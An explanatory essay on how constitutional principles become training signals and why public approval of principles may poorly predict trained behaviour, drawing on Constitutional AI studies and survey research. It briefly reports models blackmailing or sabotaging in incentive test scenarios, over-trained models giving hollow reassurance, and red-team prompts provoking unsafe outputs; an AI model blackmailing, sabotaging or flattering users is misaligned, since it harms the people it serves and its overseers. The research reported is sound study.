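# Why human endorsement of a principle may not predict its effect in training

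## How does a written principle become a training signal?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train them to act as assistants, which requires some way of marking one response as better than another. In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pay people to compare tens of thousands of pairs of responses and reward the model for producing the kind people pick. Since 2022, developers have also been able to write down what they want in plain sentences and have an AI model do much of the comparing. Each such sentence or short passage is called a principle, and the whole set or document is called a constitution.

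Developers choose principles by reading them and asking whether they sound right, and sometimes they invite the public to do the same. Anyone who approves a principle this way is also predicting, perhaps without noticing, that a model trained with it will behave as its wording suggests. But there are several steps between approving a principle and the model's behaviour, and the person approving it sees none of them.

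In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of US adults to help write a constitution. The participants backed the uncontroversial statement "AI should be respectful," among others, and it then played a part in training a real model. The researchers used the same training method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Constitutional AI* at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

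### From a sentence to a score

The method begins with the model correcting its own writing. Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model named an app for doing so. The researchers then asked it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When they asked it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, the new version advised against the hacking. They ran four such rounds per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and then fine-tuned a model (continued its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on the revised answers together with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but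 the revisions were generally less harmful, so a principle could change the output even when the model's reasoning about it was poor.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt. A separate model acts as the judge. It receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a second list of 16, and the two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". The researchers take the probabilities the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, rescale them to add up to one, and use the pair as the label.

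An invented case shows the arithmetic. A user writes that they are 58, want to leave an office job to sing professionally, and wonder whether this is stupid. Response A tells them that it is never too late to follow a dream and that their courage is inspiring. Response B tells them that the idea isn't stupid but that few singers earn a living, and suggests keeping the job until some paid work comes in. The judge receives the principle "Choose the response that is most respectful" and puts a probability of 0.56 on "(A)" and 0.14 on "(B)", with the remaining 0.30 scattered over other continuations. The label for A is then

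0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.80

and the label for B is 0.20.

These labels train a preference model, which gives any single response a score. In the standard formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A label of 0.80 therefore trains the preference model towards a gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39, between the two scores. For a near-tie of 0.52, the target gap is only 0.08, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

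How researchers convert the judge's confidence into a label matters a good deal. Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded labels than from rounding every verdict to 1 or 0. When they let the judge reason step by step before answering, it tended to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels drifted towards extreme responses. To fix this, they restricted every label to between 0.40 and 0.60. When the judge is 98% sure of A, the restricted label sets a target gap of 0.41 between the two responses' scores, whereas the raw label would set one of 3.89. The principle and the verdict are the same in both cases, so reading the principle would not reveal this almost tenfold difference.

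Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 comparisons of this kind, or roughly 11,400 per principle. They had found that averaging over several principles made the scores more robust. They added 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful response, and trained one preference model on both sets. In the last step, the assistant writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training uses those scores, rather than the principles themselves, to make high-scoring responses more likely.

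Suppose the judge favours responses like A in most cases where warmth competes with frankness. The trained model will then favour them too. Many people who approved "AI should be respectful" would have picked B, because they think candour treats the user as an adult. They had no chance to express that preference when they approved the principle, because it doesn't cover how to weigh warmth against frankness.

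### The text people approve and the text the judge reads

The text people endorse is also often different from the text used in training. Bai's judge has to choose between two responses, so it needs an instruction to choose. Huang and colleagues found that members of the public understood statements better in the form "The AI should...", so they collected statements in that form and put them to a vote. They then merged near-duplicates and reworded the results by hand to fit the template "Choose the response that...".

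| What voters saw | What the judge read |
|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | "Choose the response that is most respectful" |
| "AI should never control humans", along with two similar statements | "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| "The AI should tell the truth", along with statements on reliability and honesty | A request for the response that is as reliable, honest and close to the truth as possible |

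Huang and colleagues tried to change as little as they could, but their seemingly harmless edits changed the logic of the sentence. A response can fully satisfy "should be respectful", but "most respectful" requires the judge to prefer one of two responses even when both are perfectly civil, and thousands of such preferences can push a model well past civility into deference. The row on control shows another shift. Voters were presumably thinking about what AI systems might do in the world, whereas the judge has to find a difference in likelihood to rule humans between, say, two replies about a shopping queue. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording all involve researchers' discretion, which threatens the claim that the final principles represent what the public wanted.

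Other teams have used a language model to do the rewording. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 185 rules and value statements from AI constitutions, public submissions and psychology first into "The assistant should..." and then into "Choose the response that...". They checked the results by hand and judged that 88.5% needed no correction, which leaves about 21 that did. One of these was an instruction to choose the response that "seems like a friend", when the original meant that the assistant should seem like one. There is a less obvious error in their own example of the process, where a rule against sharing "personal user data" becomes an instruction to prefer the response that discloses no "personal information" of any kind. Read literally, that would count against a reply giving a prime minister's date of birth.

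### What has changed since 2022

For a few years, constitutions were typically lists of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) had 58, drawn from sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Most were phrased as "Choose the response that..." Anthropic arrived at many of them by trial and error. Contrary to what a careful drafter would have guessed, a broad principle about being harmless and ethical worked remarkably well, while much longer and more specific ones tended to make training less effective.

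In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasoning and leaves most decisions to the model's judgement, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for Claude and favours precision over accessibility, so a member of the public who reads it and likes it is not quite its intended reader. It also contains an example of an agreeable rule that might have bad effects in training: "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person could come to see itself as something that puts protecting itself ahead of attending to people. This is a hypothesis about training, and a reader checking whether the rule sounds responsible would have no reason to think of it.

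Claude models now also use the constitution to write training material, including texts about the constitution, sample conversations, model answers and rankings of possible responses. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the document, told an audience at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, that creating and grading training data is a more important use than giving the model instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline at Anthropic. Claude drafts a conversation in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, then rewrites the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Models trained on the result misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail or sabotage, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting step. In this kind of training, the constitution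 shapes what the examples contain as well as which of two examples is preferred.

Other developers use rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own weighted criteria and combines the scores into the reward. If the only criterion is "matches the known correct answer", this is the ordinary method for training models on mathematics or code. Most questions have no answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that researchers now use rubrics as rewards for such open-ended questions, and also alongside checkable answers. A rubric can score one response at a time, so "is respectful" could remain a standard to meet, although someone still has to decide what a response must do to earn the point.

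### Three things to measure

Claims that a principle "works" can refer to any of three quantities, each of which requires a different study. Endorsement is a person's approval of the principle on reading it, before seeing what it does. Judging agreement is how often an AI judge following the principle picks the response that people picked. Trained effect is the change in a model's behaviour caused by training with the principle.

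| Quantity | What a study has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Show people the text and record whether they approve | The public vote that Huang and colleagues held |
| Judging agreement | Give an AI judge the principle and pairs of responses that people have already compared, then count the matches | Kyrychenko and colleagues, with 185 principles and 1,800 conversations |
| Trained effect | Train two models that differ only in the principle or constitution, then compare their behaviour on new prompts | The two models of Huang and colleagues, with the same data, settings and random seed |

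The last row is by far the most expensive to measure. Isolating one principle takes a training run with it and another without it, so researchers tend to compare whole constitutions. Even with a clean comparison, they must still decide what to measure in the trained models. Huang and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of whether their models followed their constitutions. They also note that they could have shown voters examples of model behaviour to make the abstract statements concrete.

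High endorsement does not guarantee high judging agreement, because approving a sentence settles very few of the close calls the judge has to make. Kyrychenko and colleagues found an average judging agreement of 57.8% across all their principles, compared with 50% by chance. The best principle reached 62.5%. Their judge was Llama-3-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

Even when a judge applying a principle agrees with people's choices, training on its labels may not have the intended effect. The preference model learns only from differences that occur in the response pairs, and it blends the labels from one principle with those from all the others. Reinforcement learning then favors any response that scores well, including responses unlike any the judge compared. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their models began assuring users who had sent hostile prompts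 that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Anthropic's 58 principles, then had a judge compare its responses with the original model's, one principle at a time. In conversations about harm, a principle on respect for human rights had matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, among the highest rates, but the trained model won only 34% of comparisons judged by that principle. A principle on caution with medical advice had matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time overall, barely better than chance, but the trained model won 62% of comparisons judged by it. Because the model learned from all 58 principles together, these win rates cannot show what either principle would do alone, but they do show that how well a principle matches people's choices can be a very poor guide to how the trained model scores on it.

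Checking the training examples themselves doesn't reliably predict their effect either. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts, using an AI judge to keep only those in which the assistant resisted a temptation much like the ones in their tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport and the second took more pro-American political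 positions, a difference that grading the chats could not have revealed.

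## What does it measure when people approve of a principle?

A person who ticks "agree" beside "AI should be respectful" is answering a survey question. Political scientists and psychologists were studying such answers long before anyone wrote principles for AI, and much of what they found gives reason to doubt that agreement with a principle predicts its effect in training.

### Agreeing with the rule and rejecting the case

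Political theorists of the 1950s commonly held that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic principles. To test this, Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, both university towns. They read out five general statements, such as "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions", and ten specific cases derived from them. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with the general statements. Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten cases. On six of them, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

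One of the general statements was that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. This implies that citizens who pay no tax should be able to vote in a city referendum on spending tax money. Highly educated voters gave the most consistent answers in the study, yet 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote in such a referendum. Prothro and Grigg had even designed the study to favor finding agreement, by choosing towns with many educated people and surveying only registered voters.

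They suggest a reason for the gap. Voters who would not let a Communist give a speech still endorsed free speech in general, so they were probably reacting to Communism. A specific case adds a consideration that the general statement leaves out, as frankness did with "AI should be respectful", and people then have to weigh it against the principle.

What people say about a specific case doesn't reliably predict their behaviour either. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor there a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to obstruct the campaign. People's conduct was closer to the general principle than their answers were, which Prothro and Grigg attributed largely to apathy.

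McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, took up their challenge and compared political elites with the wider electorate. According to the lecture slides *McClosky: Democratic Values Scale*, the main results were much the same: people supported abstract statements more than their application, and the more articulate part of the population agreed more, though not completely. Hicks, McKee and Smith (2020), in *Contemporary Views of Liberal Democracy and the 2016 Presidential Election*, repeated the study with 26 questions and found that Americans had become more hostile to some standard democratic procedures, which suggests that approval of a principle can change over time.

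### Answers with no opinion behind them

Someone who endorses free speech but would silence a Communist has conflicting views. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, found that many people who answer a policy question have no view on it at all. He drew on a study that asked the same Americans the same questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Researchers now call an answer with no stable opinion behind it a non-attitude.

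If 13 people in 20 give the same answer both times they are asked a question, perhaps only six of them hold a real opinion. Suppose that everyone either holds a fixed opinion or picks one of two sides at random. If six people hold an opinion, the other 14 are guessing, and on average seven of those will pick the same side twice by luck, which brings the total to 13.

Converse had evidence that people did divide roughly this way. Their first answer predicted their third as well as their second did. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the second would have predicted the third better, because it was more recent. On one question, about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, a mixture of fixed opinions and coin flips fitted the answers almost perfectly. Converse estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion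 on it. The fit was looser on the other questions, where a small group did seem to be changing its mind.

Converse checked whether bad wording explained the unsteady answers by picking out people who had brought up a subject, such as race relations, without prompting elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the fixed questions on that subject were much steadier, so the wording was good enough for people who had already thought about it. This matters for votes about AI because voters may be meeting some of the questions for the first time. Nearly everyone has a view about lying, but far fewer have one about which of two chatbot replies is "less risky for humanity in the long run", a phrase from one of the original principles of Constitutional AI.

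### Opinions that people form while answering

A person may have no view before reading a question, form one sincerely while reading it, and form a different one if the question is asked differently. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often build their preferences while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent.

His best evidence comes from gambling. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and his fellow psychologist Lichtenstein offered people a choice between two bets. The safer one gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. On average the two are worth exactly the same:

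11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9 chips

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9 chips

People chose the two bets about equally often. Slovic and Lichtenstein also asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they set a price, and give more weight to the odds when they choose. In a later experiment, he and two colleagues replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two, and such reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

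The economists Grether and Plott designed a series of experiments to discredit the result but reproduced it instead. Others eventually made the reversals disappear in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent.

Asking people to approve a principle and asking them to choose between two responses are likewise two ways of asking about the same values. People notice the attractive word in a principle, but when they compare responses they may notice the tone, the length or a piece of unwelcome advice. If Slovic is right, someone can sincerely both approve the principle and pick the response it counts against, and have no deeper preference that settles which answer was the mistake. A voter who never sees what a principle does to a model also lacks the feedback that made people in those markets consistent.

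Opinions formed in this way may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that when people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, the shift had disappeared a week later. In a second experiment, it had disappeared within 15 minutes.

### One word, several meanings

Even someone with a firm and lasting opinion of a principle may understand it differently from its drafter. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which means informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third.

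Three readers who would all approve "AI should be helpful", both now and a year later, could still want different things from a reply to the 58-year-old office worker who wants to sing professionally. A reader who takes help to mean emotional support would want the reply to praise the worker's courage. One who takes it to mean information would want the reply to mention how few singers earn a living. One who is looking for a plan would care most about the suggestion to keep the job until paid singing work comes in.

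Measurement non-invariance means that the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each person answers consistently. Researchers have to ask people what they took the wording to mean, or look for groups whose answers follow different patterns.

A principle can also win more approval because people read it differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that ambiguous drafting helps legislators agree, because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. Suppose 90 voters divide evenly among the three meanings of "helpful" and each will accept only their own. A principle that spelled out any one meaning would get 30 votes, whereas "AI should be helpful" would get all 90. A process that keeps the statements with the broadest support will therefore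 tend to favour vague ones.

He and colleagues criticize the vagueness of some principles in the public constitution that Huang and colleagues assembled, such as those asking for the response that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". They don't regard vagueness as a fault in itself. Legislators often leave a law open on purpose because they can't foresee every circumstance, and they can rely on agencies and courts to work out the details later, with the help of records of what the drafters intended. The lists of principles used in Constitutional AI came with no such record, so the AI judge has to interpret them itself, and different judges may interpret them differently. The explanations in Anthropic's 2026 constitution partly provide such a record.

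### Evidence from the people who rate AI responses

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in the ratings that researchers collect from people, usually called annotators, to study or train AI systems. They sorted the answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What Ghafouri and colleagues would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires an answer | Discard it or give it less weight |
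| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A misreading or a confusing task | Repair the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a settled one | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

Since a single answer could belong to any of the four, they propose checking whether a person answers consistently over time, across different wordings, when two options swap places, and across questions about the same value. They ran the first two checks on existing data.

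The check over time used PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person scored an identical exchange on separate occasions and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they illustrate unstable answers but don't show how common they are. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of whether an exchange gives anyone a reason to prefer one score to another.

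In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, so they can be used to test the effect of wording. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Differences of more than 30 points were five times as common for the reactor prompts as for a harmless pair about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied. These figures depend on one researcher's judgement that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

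Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict. They gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts as more harmful than the others did, by 13.19 points on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators, a realistic size for this kind of work, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the panel's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

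The 13 points are the gap in mean ratings between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators, though the abstract presents them as the shift from filtering out the inconsistent half. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by about half as much, six to seven points. Verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when the researchers kept only the consistent half, but they also flipped on 11 when the researchers kept only the inconsistent half. Some of the flipping may therefore come from who happens to be on a small panel.

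A higher ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator is less sure of their opinions. Someone who gives every privacy prompt about 95 will have a very low ratio, while someone who carefully separates trivial breaches of privacy from serious ones will have a higher one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by this ratio would produce a better preference model.

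People in both datasets rated responses and prompts, not principles. Ghafouri and colleagues say that their argument extends to the principles behind Constitutional AI, which is a reasonable extrapolation, but they did not measure this. They note that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question. A principle is closer to the abstract questions that Converse studied, so by that reasoning approval of principles should be less stable than these ratings, but testing this would require a study of principles.

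### When approval deserves weight

Approval can reflect a real attitude. Most of the PluriHarms ratings barely moved when the wording changed, and the people in Converse's study who cared about a subject gave answers almost as stable as their loyalty to a political party. In *Belief Systems Today*, a review of the research that followed Converse, Kinder (2006) argues that attitudes people hold with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference, drawn from earlier survey research, and all four can be adapted to principles.

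| Sign | What it would look like for a principle |
|---|---|
| Stability over time | The same person approves it again some weeks later |
| Robustness to wording | The person also approves a version that means the same in different words |
| Fit with related attitudes | Someone who approves a principle on privacy also objects to an AI system giving out home addresses |
| Prediction of choices | Shown two responses without the principle, the person picks the one it favours |

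Checking for the first sign costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would add $250. A developer who holds a public vote could ask the same voters about some of the statements again.

The link between approving a principle and choosing by it matters most for predicting what the principle will do in training. The voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee would probably have endorsed majority rule again a month later, however it was worded, and many of them would still have kept non-taxpayers out of the referendum. Testing this link also requires pairs of responses on which different readings of the principle disagree. If one reply to the would-be singer is kind and well informed and the other is rude and wrong, people who mean different things by "helpful" will all pick the first. Approval of a principle against helping anyone build a bomb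 would probably predict choices even on difficult pairs, because most people who approve it have much the same cases in mind.

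## Does training on a better-liked constitution give a better-behaved model?

Developers train models on whole constitutions, so the most direct way to test whether approval predicts behavior is to ask people which of two constitutions they prefer, train a model on each, and compare the models. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Preferences*. About four in five people preferred the same constitution. The two models scored almost identically on standard benchmarks but responded very differently to prompts meant to provoke harm.

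### Where the two constitutions came from

The less popular constitution came from Inverse Constitutional AI. Ordinary Constitutional AI uses principles to choose between responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead look for principles that would explain choices people have already made. They show a language model two responses and the person's choice, and ask for a rule behind it, such as "select the more polite output". After many pairs, they group similar rules and keep one from each group. A model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the rule as irrelevant. The rules with the most correct votes, after subtracting incorrect ones, become the constitution. Findeis and colleagues measure its quality by how often a model using it to judge the pairs agrees with the original choices.

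A model that judges responses by a set of principles can have high agreement with preference labels even when nobody would endorse the principles. Findeis and colleagues flipped every label in a set of human choices, so that the response people had rejected counted as the preferred one. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the flipped labels on new pairs.

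The method has to infer why people chose as they did, and many explanations can fit the same choice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that constitutions with quite different content could reconstruct the same choices equally well. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English. The other says it doesn't know the two words and asks what they mean. An annotator preferred the second, writing that the first sounded dismissive and "a little snarky". A model might instead attribute the preference to the second response being more detailed.

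Bell and colleagues therefore based their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, on reasons that people had written down. Half of the principles come from annotators' explanations of their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset. A language model rephrases each explanation as a general principle, groups similar principles and summarises each group, and the researchers keep the summaries that best predict people's choices. The other half come from PRISM, whose participants, before chatting with any models, described how they wanted AI to behave. These statements aren't linked to choices, so the researchers favour groups of closely similar statements, treating the similarity as a rough sign of consensus.

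They added the second source because people comparing responses mostly comment on faults they can see, and today's chatbots rarely insult anyone. Words about safety appeared in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 10.7% of the PRISM statements. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%.

Each method produced ten principles. The grounded constitution includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and a principle on acting impartially and ethically. The inverse constitution, which Bell and colleagues derived from the HelpSteer2 choices alone, is almost entirely about style and thoroughness, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". None of its principles mentions harm, truth or fairness.

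### Liking the set without liking its parts

Bell and colleagues showed both constitutions to 51 people in the United States. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 the inverse one. For governing AI used by the whole population, 40 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 the inverse one, with one tie. The grounded constitution also won by 43 to 2 on moral grounding. Its lead was smaller on whether a diverse community could accept the principles (25 to 10) and on whether the principles were consistent with each other (25 to 9), with 16 ties on each.

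The most common reason people gave was factual accuracy, which came up in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preference. Everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness preferred the grounded constitution. Most of those who preferred the inverse constitution expected more direct answers from it or found the text shorter and clearer.

Another 50 people rated principles one at a time, three from each constitution, and the preference disappeared. On a five-point scale, average personal agreement was 4.44 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for the inverse ones. The inverse principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The highest-rated of the 20 principles was "Directly answer the user's specific request", which came from the constitution most people had rejected. The principle on factual information came tenth, even though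 accuracy was the main reason people gave for choosing the constitution that contained it.

This is because hardly anyone objects to a detailed, well-explained answer. The problem with the inverse constitution is what it leaves out, and someone who sees one principle at a time can't notice an omission. People voting on separate statements can't notice one either, so a constitution made up entirely of popular statements could still be unpopular.

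### What the two models did

Bell and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each constitution. They used 2,000 prompts for the critique and revision stage and 4,000 for comparisons, which gave about 400 comparisons per principle, compared with roughly 11,400 in the original Constitutional AI experiment. They used direct preference optimisation instead of training a preference model and then using reinforcement learning. This method adjusts the assistant itself to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

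They tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. They also gave both models 100 prompts from a collection designed to provoke unsafe responses, then sorted the responses by theme themselves.

| Measure | Grounded constitution | Inverse constitution |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it for personal use | 41 of 51 | 10 of 51 |
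| Average agreement with its single principles (out of 5) | 4.44 | 4.57 |
| MMLU accuracy | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| BBQ accuracy | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| BBQ bias score on ambiguous questions (lower is better) | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Provocative prompts that led to harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Provocative prompts that led to harm reduction or redirection | 75% | 37% |

People favored one constitution over the other by four to one, but the models trained on them scored about the same on the benchmarks. This is unsurprising for MMLU, since training on either constitution doesn't teach a model chemistry or law. MMLU is also a poor test of the accuracy that people said they wanted, because a model can answer its questions correctly and still write a misleading article on request. The BBQ result is more informative, because impartiality is a principle in the grounded constitution but not in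 the inverse one. But each model got fewer than 8% of the ambiguous questions right, where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so the benchmark may have been unlikely to show a difference between them.

The responses to provocative prompts do differ in the direction readers would have expected, and a gap of 26 percentage points over 100 prompts is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. However, the researchers who invented the grounded method also labelled the responses, and they don't report doing so without knowing which model had written each one. Some of the labels are debatable. Asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the inverse model described a rumour about a waterproof phone and warned repeatedly that it was false. The researchers labelled this as misinformation and as a harmful or violent suggestion. In another example,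 the two models gave the same polite refusal, word for word, to a request for a story to ruin Scarlett Johansson's reputation.

Even if the gap is real, approval may not explain it. The judge using the grounded constitution had instructions to avoid harmful information, and the training prompts came from the same collection of provocations as the test prompts. A badly worded ban on harmful information that readers disliked might have worked just as well. The two constitutions also differ in length (111 words against 63) and in variety, since about half of the inverse principles call for some form of detail or explanation. To separate approval from content, researchers would need two constitutions that cover the same topics but differ in how much people like them.

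The result does suggest a more limited use for readers' judgement. People noticed that one constitution ignored safety, and the model trained on that constitution gave more unsafe responses. They would have found it harder to predict the size of the difference, partly because the training also included instructions they never saw. When Bell and colleagues asked a model to revise its responses, they also told it to refuse unsafe requests, whichever constitution it was using. Without that instruction, the inverse model might have given even more unsafe responses.

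### The constitution that the public wrote

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. They asked them to use Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training couldn't carry out, which left 275.

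Polis sorted the voters into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, an estimate of how widely both groups supported it:

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 85% of each group supported would score 0.7225 (0.85 × 0.85), just under the cut-off. A statement with unanimous support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.70 and fail, although its average support is also 85%. This rule also excluded contradictory proposals that split the groups.

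The researchers set the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's constitution at the time. After merging and rewording, they had 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58. About half of the concepts overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

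They trained one model on each constitution, which they called the Public and Standard models, and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Bias on BBQ | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
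| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

Elo is the rating system used in chess, and here it summarises which model's responses people preferred in conversation. A lead of 22 points corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

so people judged the Standard model more harmless in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this only just statistically significant, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the two models as equivalent on harmlessness. In their 2023 announcement, they had reported no significant difference. The gap is small under any description, but it favours the constitution that the public didn't write.

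The Public model did better on bias. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. The announcement calls the overall difference "clear but small". The results for the nine bias categories all come from the same two models, so they aren't nine separate confirmations.

Although Americans wrote the public constitution, the model trained on it gave answers to political survey questions that were slightly less like Americans' own. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, and the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. Many voters might be happy with that, since people can want a neutral assistant without wanting one that shares their politics. A lower score on this benchmark could therefore mean that the principle was working.

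### Why so much text changed and so little behaviour did

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how developers shape AI behaviour, takes the Public model's equal or better scores as a sign that alignment could become more democratic. The scores show that developers can use public input without obviously damaging a model. But two models would also get equal scores if their constitutions had hardly affected them, and then who wrote the principles would matter much less.

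There was little reason to expect some of the measures to change. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human comparisons, and the constitution was used only in the harmlessness training. Similar scores for maths, knowledge and helpfulness mainly show that the new constitution didn't make the model worse in those areas.

The principles also had few chances to make a difference. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts to train both models, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. For example, a principle about accessibility gives no reason to prefer one response over another when the request is for help with shoplifting. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) tested original Constitutional AI principles on preference data and found that each was irrelevant or favoured neither response in more than half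 of the comparisons. If the same is true here, researchers could replace many principles without changing most of the labels much.

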